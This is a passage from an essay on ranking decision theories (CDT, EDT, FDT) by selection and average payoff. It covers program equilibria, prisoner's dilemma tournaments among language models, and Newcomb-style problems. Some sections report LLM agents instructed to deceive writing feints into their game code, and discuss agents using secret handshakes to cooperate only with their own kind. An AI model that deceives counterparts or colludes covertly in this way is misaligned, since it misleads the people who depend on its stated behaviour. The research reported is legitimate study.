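A developer who follows CDT has good reason to submit either program, because the program's code causes the opponent to cooperate. Published code therefore makes cooperation possible in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without anyone following EDT or FDT.

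This works only if the published program is the one that runs. An operator who published CliqueBot's code but secretly ran a defector would earn 10 from every genuine CliqueBot. Instructions in ordinary language also do not determine exactly what an agent built on a language model will do, so someone who reads them can estimate the agent's behaviour but usually cannot prove anything about it.

Duclaux and colleagues' extended model allows for such uncertainty by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be running. A program might learn, for instance, only that its opponent belongs to the same family of models. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged under replicator dynamics, in which a program's share of the population grows when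 it earns more than the average.

### Can language models play these games?

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84% when random strings replaced every name in the code. Models made more mistakes about programs that choose partly at random.

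They then had Kimi K2 write the programs for both players. Each program could read its opponent's code, and after every ten-round match the model could study the other side's program and write a new one. A run lasted ten matches, and the researchers repeated each pairing ten times. They told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

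The deceptive agents were the only ones to write feints into their code, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. The same was true in a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose points when somebody else takes a coin of their colour. Being able to read code may have partly protected the opponents, but testing that would require a comparison in which the code was hidden.

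Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also let the three kinds of agent compete in an evolving population, and report that the population approached program equilibria. Defection is also an equilibrium, so this result alone doesn't show whether the agents cooperated. They mention an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies failed to reach cooperative equilibria, so learners may not find cooperation even when published code makes it stable.

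### Tournaments between language models

Other researchers have let models choose each move themselves. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against classic strategies. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, depending on the tournament. In one tournament, the researchers kept adding an agent that moved at random to prevent the population from stabilising.

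Whether an agent that maximises its own payoff should cooperate depends on the chance of another round. Suppose each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. If the agent's partner cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever, defecting gains the agent 3 now and loses it 3 in every later round. If the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, there are nine later rounds on average, and at 25% there are three, so the agent should cooperate in both cases. At 75% the average is a third of a round, so it should defect.

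In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), researchers instead assigned models an attitude by asking them to write an aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategy. They turned each description into a Python program and had the programs play matches of 1,000 rounds. They then studied which mixtures emerged when higher-scoring strategies spread. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Such errors lower the scores of strictly reciprocal strategies, because each mistake sets off a series of retaliations. Two agents that copy each other's last move would average 7 without errors and only 5.5 with them.

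In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), a model plays against classic strategies and receives the match history as a series of messages. The model's wins and points lead grew with the number of rounds. The researchers warn that the prompt's wording matters a great deal, and that a prompt praising defection would bias the results. Such a tournament therefore compares combinations of a model and a prompt. If a developer can change an agent's strategy by rewriting a sentence in the prompt, selection may act mostly on the prompt.

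None of these repeated games can show whether selection favours one decision procedure over another. An agent following CDT would also cooperate in a long match, because its cooperation causes its partner to cooperate later. To tell the procedures apart, researchers would need one-shot games between copies, or games with predictors, in which the agents' results determined which of them spread.

### What buyers would reward

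The tournaments score each agent by its own points, but a deployed agent spreads when people choose to use it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that such agents act for somebody. A user does not want a financial agent to give away money without permission, or a negotiator to split the difference when a better deal is available. Buyers who can measure results would therefore favour agents that bring their users higher payoffs, and an agent's reputation would matter when it affects those payoffs. In the earlier investor example, a user gets 2 if their agent is known to repay and 1 if it is known to cheat, so buyers would choose the honest agent even if they did not care about honesty.

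Buyers can also punish a developer for a choice that helps its own users. Suppose agents meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma for their users, one company supplies 60% of the agents, and every agent defects, so every user gets 4. If the company makes its agents cooperate with everyone, its own users' average rises to 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6, but its rivals' users now average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Buyers who compare results will switch to the rivals, and once the company's share falls below half, its remaining users get less than the 4 they started with.

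The company does better if its agents use a secret handshake to recognise each other and cooperate only among themselves. Its users then average 5.8 while its rivals' users get 4, so the company attracts buyers, and its advantage grows with its market share. But a rival's agent that could mimic the company's agents would get its user 7.6.

All this assumes that buyers can tell which agents get good results. In the coin market, a buyer who compared two traders' records after 100 rounds would pick the less accurate one about 18% of the time. Buyers who look only at the best recent records could do much worse. Suppose 1,000 trading agents each bet everything on heads in every round, each on a different coin, at a price of 0.55. After five rounds, about 78 of them would have multiplied their money by 20 and the rest would have nothing. Those 78 would top the rankings because they were lucky,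 and they too would eventually lose everything if they kept betting this way.

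## Can selection supply the problems on which decision theories are ranked?

Buyers who compare trading agents' records rank them by average performance on whatever problems those agents happened to meet. Some philosophers propose to rank decision theories in a similar way. If problem i makes up a share f_i of all problems, and agents using procedure d average a payoff of π(d, i) in it, the procedure's score is

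S(d) = Σ f_i·π(d, i).

The payoffs usually follow from the description of each problem, but the frequencies do not.

Suppose the only problems are Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, and that smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent. An EDT agent averages $979,000 more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 less in the smoking lesion. EDT therefore ranks above CDT unless lesion problems are at least 979 times as common as Newcomb problems. FDT agents take the better option in both problems, so FDT never ranks below EDT or CDT, whatever the mix.

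*Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (Horwich) argues that our intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, because the two theories recommend the same acts in normal circumstances. For the same reason, a distribution of problems that accurately represents everyday decisions can still fail to rank one theory above the other.

### Should averages decide between theories?

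In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that, for agents with limited time and ability, the better decision theories are those with the best weighted average of success over a stipulated set of problems. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests a drug while holding everything else equal. He finds similar ideas in Gauthier, who called a disposition rational if no alternative would give the agent a higher expected utility, and in Christopher Meacham, who thinks we have some reason to favour a theory if its users generally end up richer. Greene suspects that no theory is best in every suitable problem, in which case the ranking depends on the weights.

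Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether to test acts or theories. Testing acts favours taking both boxes, while testing theories favours those that recommend taking one. Someone who thinks rationality depends on the effects of acts can therefore accept that rational agents end up poorer than those who take one box.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, agrees in spirit with judging decision theories by the utility they achieve, but finds the standard too ambiguous as Yudkowsky and Soares use it. He imagines an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. An agent following functional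 decision theory takes the left box and dies.

Agents disposed to take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, so they save $100 nearly every time. They do better on average unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks taking the left box is plainly wrong for someone who can see the bomb, and the average payoff is not an answer to that objection.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he still rejects its recommendations. A perfect distribution of decision problems would not change his mind, though it could help an engineer find the decision rule that would bring an agent the most lifetime utility.

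### Counting problems

The engineer must first decide what counts as one problem. In one version of Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, the blackmailer always writes to agents who would pay and mistakenly writes to 0.09% of those who would refuse.

| | Average loss per letter received | Average loss per agent the blackmailer considers |
|---|---|---|
| **Would pay** | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Would refuse** | $1,000,000 | $900 |

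Payers do better than refusers per letter received but worse per potential victim. Selection acts on all potential victims, since an agent that never receives a letter also leaves offspring. The frequencies in the formula must therefore be those of situations that the agent's procedure has not yet affected.

Greene leaves out problems that reward or punish agents for the theory they follow. A flu drug isn't worse than a placebo, he argues, just because somebody poisons everyone who takes it. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to compare theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They admit that fairness is hard to define. A game that punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would meets this definition, because the outcome depends only on actions, yet that agent always loses.

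Payoffs from unfair problems affect selection just as other payoffs do. For example, the discriminating residents described earlier defected against every outsider. If the outsiders followed a different decision theory, their low payoffs would count against them in selection but would be weak evidence of how well they decide.

Greene also sets aside predictions made before the agent existed, because he says they test whatever produced the agent and not the agent's own decision-making. But selection also acts on whatever produces agents. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box after examining an agent's parents, and children inherit their parents' procedure. With 99% accuracy, families of one-boxers average $990,000 and families of two-boxers $11,000. If richer agents have more children, one-boxers spread, although no child's procedure affected its own box.

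### Three distributions that selection might supply

One candidate is the distribution of problems that shaped an agent's ancestors or its training. This distribution is a matter of fact, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to help a favoured theory. It may also explain why the agent has its decision procedure. Schwarz accepts that problems structurally similar to blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma between twins arguably came up a lot in our evolutionary history, although he thinks that Newcomb's problem itself practically never arises in a world like ours. But developers choose many of the problems an AI system is trained on, and they could choose ones that suit a particular theory.

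The present distribution consists of the problems that agents now set one another. It is relevant because an agent has to deal with the people and machines around it, not with those its ancestors met. Researchers could also measure it, including how accurately agents predict each other.

The stable distribution consists of the problems that agents would meet in a population that newcomers cannot invade. A ranking of decision theories based on this distribution will last longer than one based on a changing population, where some of the problems will soon disappear. For example, if agents known to refuse blackmail replace those who pay, blackmail stops being profitable and blackmail letters become rare.

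### Rankings that depend on who is present

Suppose nobody can observe anybody else's type in the coordination game with payoffs 6, 0, 5 and 2. Agents using one procedure expect others to aim for the better equilibrium, so they choose A. Agents using another procedure treat their opponent's two actions as equally likely, so they expect 3 from A and 3.5 from B, and choose B. If a share x of the population plays A, A-players average 6x and B-players average 2 + 3x.

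| Share who play A | A-players average | B-players average |
|---|---|---|
| nearly 0% | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 3.5 |
| 67% | 4 | 4 |
| nearly 100% | 6 | 5 |

A-players do better only when they make up more than two thirds of the population. A ranking of the two procedures based on the present distribution therefore depends on whether the share of A-players is currently above or below two thirds.

There can be more than one stable distribution, so using a stable one doesn't remove the difficulty. By the theorem of Dekel and colleagues about hidden preferences, a population that always plays A and one that always plays B are both stable. A-players rank higher in the first population and B-players in the second.

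Greene's own example of learning from success has this feature. Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails and offered a prize if they matched a partner in another room. A large majority say heads, so a person who says heads wins more often than one who picks at random. In a population where most people said tails, the rule "say heads" would do worse than picking at random.

Giving every procedure an equal share of the population doesn't avoid the problem, because the ranking then depends on how finely we divide the procedures. With one A-playing procedure and one B-playing procedure, B-players score higher. But if we list three slightly different A-playing procedures alongside the B-playing one, A-players make up 75% of the population and average 4.5, while B-players average 4.25. The ranking also depends on what agents can observe. With equal shares, Topper's FDT agents outperformed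 CDT agents only if the signal of their opponent's type was right more than about 64% of the time.

We also learn little by ranking procedures on the problems that arise in a stable population, because we need to know which procedures survive before we can construct the distribution of those problems. If everyone in the population uses one procedure, no rare newcomer can do better, so that procedure comes first or ties for first by definition. If several procedures coexist in fixed proportions, they must have equal fitness, so they tie.

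Some games have no stable population. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has none when agents observe each other's preferences only some of the time. If the population cycles, averaging over the whole cycle again gives a tie, because every type ends the cycle with the same share it started with, so no type has grown faster than another overall.

The past distribution of problems also depends on which agents were present, because they set problems for each other. But that population is now fixed, so the past distribution gives one ranking of decision theories, while the other distributions may give several or none.

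### How common must a problem be?

Selection can only shape behaviour on a problem that makes enough difference to fitness. Suppose a simple procedure averages a in a rare problem and b in all others. A more complex procedure earns g more in the rare problem and the same elsewhere, but running it lowers average fitness by c. If the rare problem has frequency f, their averages are

simple: f·a + (1 − f)·b

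complex: f·(a + g) + (1 − f)·b − c.

The difference is f·g − c, so selection favours the complex procedure only if f·g is greater than c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one encounter in 1,000 is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. An agent with the complex procedure cooperates and gets 7, while one with the simple procedure defects and gets 4, so g is 3. If the complex procedure lowers average fitness by 0.002, its net advantage is 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001. It would have no advantage if such encounters were rarer than one in 1,500.

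This advantage is small. If agents average 4 in all other encounters and leave offspring in proportion to their fitness, the complex procedure takes about 28,000 generations to grow from 0.1% of the population to half. In a population much smaller than about 4,000, chance would usually matter more than this advantage.

A procedure that helps in several rare problems can spread even if no single one is common enough to favour it. If there are ten kinds of problem, each with a frequency of one in 10,000 and a gain of 3, the total gain is again 0.003. The agent needs only one procedure for all ten, so the loss from having it is still 0.002.

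Schwarz would instead build a successful agent by giving a CDT agent concern for others. If one special taste lowered fitness by 0.0005 and covered all of the 0.1% of encounters that are with copies, it would do better than the complex procedure. But if the ten kinds of problem needed ten such tastes, together they would lower fitness by 0.005, more than the 0.003 they added.

Concern for others doesn't always help, either. In a voting problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, voting costs each agent $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten in a group vote. A CDT agent that expects the other nine to stay home has no reason to vote even if it cares about them, because its vote alone helps nobody. FDT agents vote if they know that they all reason alike. A *Homo moralis*, which gives some weight to what would happen if everybody acted as it does, also votes if that weight is above 0.1%.

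The same condition can favour a simple procedure that makes mistakes. Topper notes that correlations are easier to identify than causes, and that EDT would work well for a robot that vacuums a grid, because its actions correlate only with their effects. If EDT raised fitness by 0.002 compared with CDT, but EDT agents lost 3 in each lesion problem, EDT would spread as long as fewer than one problem in 1,500 was a lesion problem. A ranking that ignored the effort of finding causes would put CDT first.

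### When fitness and values differ

Selection ranks procedures by fitness, while a decision theory is supposed to help agents achieve whatever they value. Greene insists that decision theory is neutral about which ultimate aims are rational. A ranking by fitness therefore answers his question only for agents that value fitness, or whose values happen to agree with it.

Schwarz's procreation example shows how much reproductive success and welfare can diverge. An agent knows that having children would make its life miserable. It also believes that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Under FDT, it reasons that it would probably not exist if FDT recommended childlessness, and it values even a miserable existence, so it has children. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and lives much better. Schwarz offers this as a case where FDT agents do worse, but selection would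 favour them because only they leave children.

Even for agents that value offspring, ranking by Σ f_i·π(d, i) can place highest a type that eventually loses out to others if all members of a type share the same good and bad years, as in the earlier example of mild and harsh weather.

### Problems that past selection never tested

An agent may also meet problems that were missing from its past. Suppose a system never met copies of itself during training. In the illustration above, the complex procedure would then lower fitness by 0.002 with no benefit to offset this, and selection would remove it. If 1% of the system's encounters after release were with copies, the complex procedure would have earned 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028 more on average than the one that survived.

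If developers can foresee the new frequencies, they can use them in the formula instead of the old ones. They can work out the payoff of an explicitly stated decision theory in a new problem from the theory itself. They can't do this for a trained system whose procedure they don't know, so they would have to test the system on that problem or one close enough to it.

### Is a measured distribution better than a chosen one?

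Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the complaint that FDT's success in "hand-picked dilemmas" may not reflect its performance elsewhere. They reply that FDT agents are no more deluded about what they control than CDT agents are. This defends FDT's reasoning but doesn't show that the dilemmas are typical. A distribution of problems based on real decisions would answer the complaint more directly, and supporters of this approach can say that even a rough measurement is better than a list drawn up by a theory's advocates.

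We can test this reply with a hypothetical survey of 10,000 real decisions that finds 100 lesion problems and no Newcomb problems. With the dollar amounts used above, CDT ranks above EDT by an average of $10 per decision. But if Newcomb problems made up 0.03% of all decisions, EDT would be ahead by about $284 per decision, and a survey of this size would still have about a 5% chance of missing them. CDT's lead disappears if one decision in 98,000 is a Newcomb problem. To rule that out with 95% confidence, researchers would need to examine nearly 300,000 decisions and find no Newcomb problems.

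The survey would also have to record how each prediction was made, because two surveys could find the same number of accurate predictors and still support different rankings. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. A Scot finds the million whichever procedure she uses, so she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. If the predictor relied on each person's past choices instead, people who regularly took one box would end up richer. But a CDT agent who expected further predictions would also take one box, to protect its record.

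The supporters are right that measurement limits what an advocate can claim, since nobody could reasonably give Newcomb's problem half the weight after such a survey. If we ignore the cost of running each procedure, FDT still ranks at least as high as both rivals at every frequency consistent with the results. Once we include that cost, the order of FDT and CDT is uncertain too. At a frequency of 0.03%, FDT would be worth using if it cost less than about $294 extra per decision, but at a frequency of zero, any extra cost would put it behind CDT.
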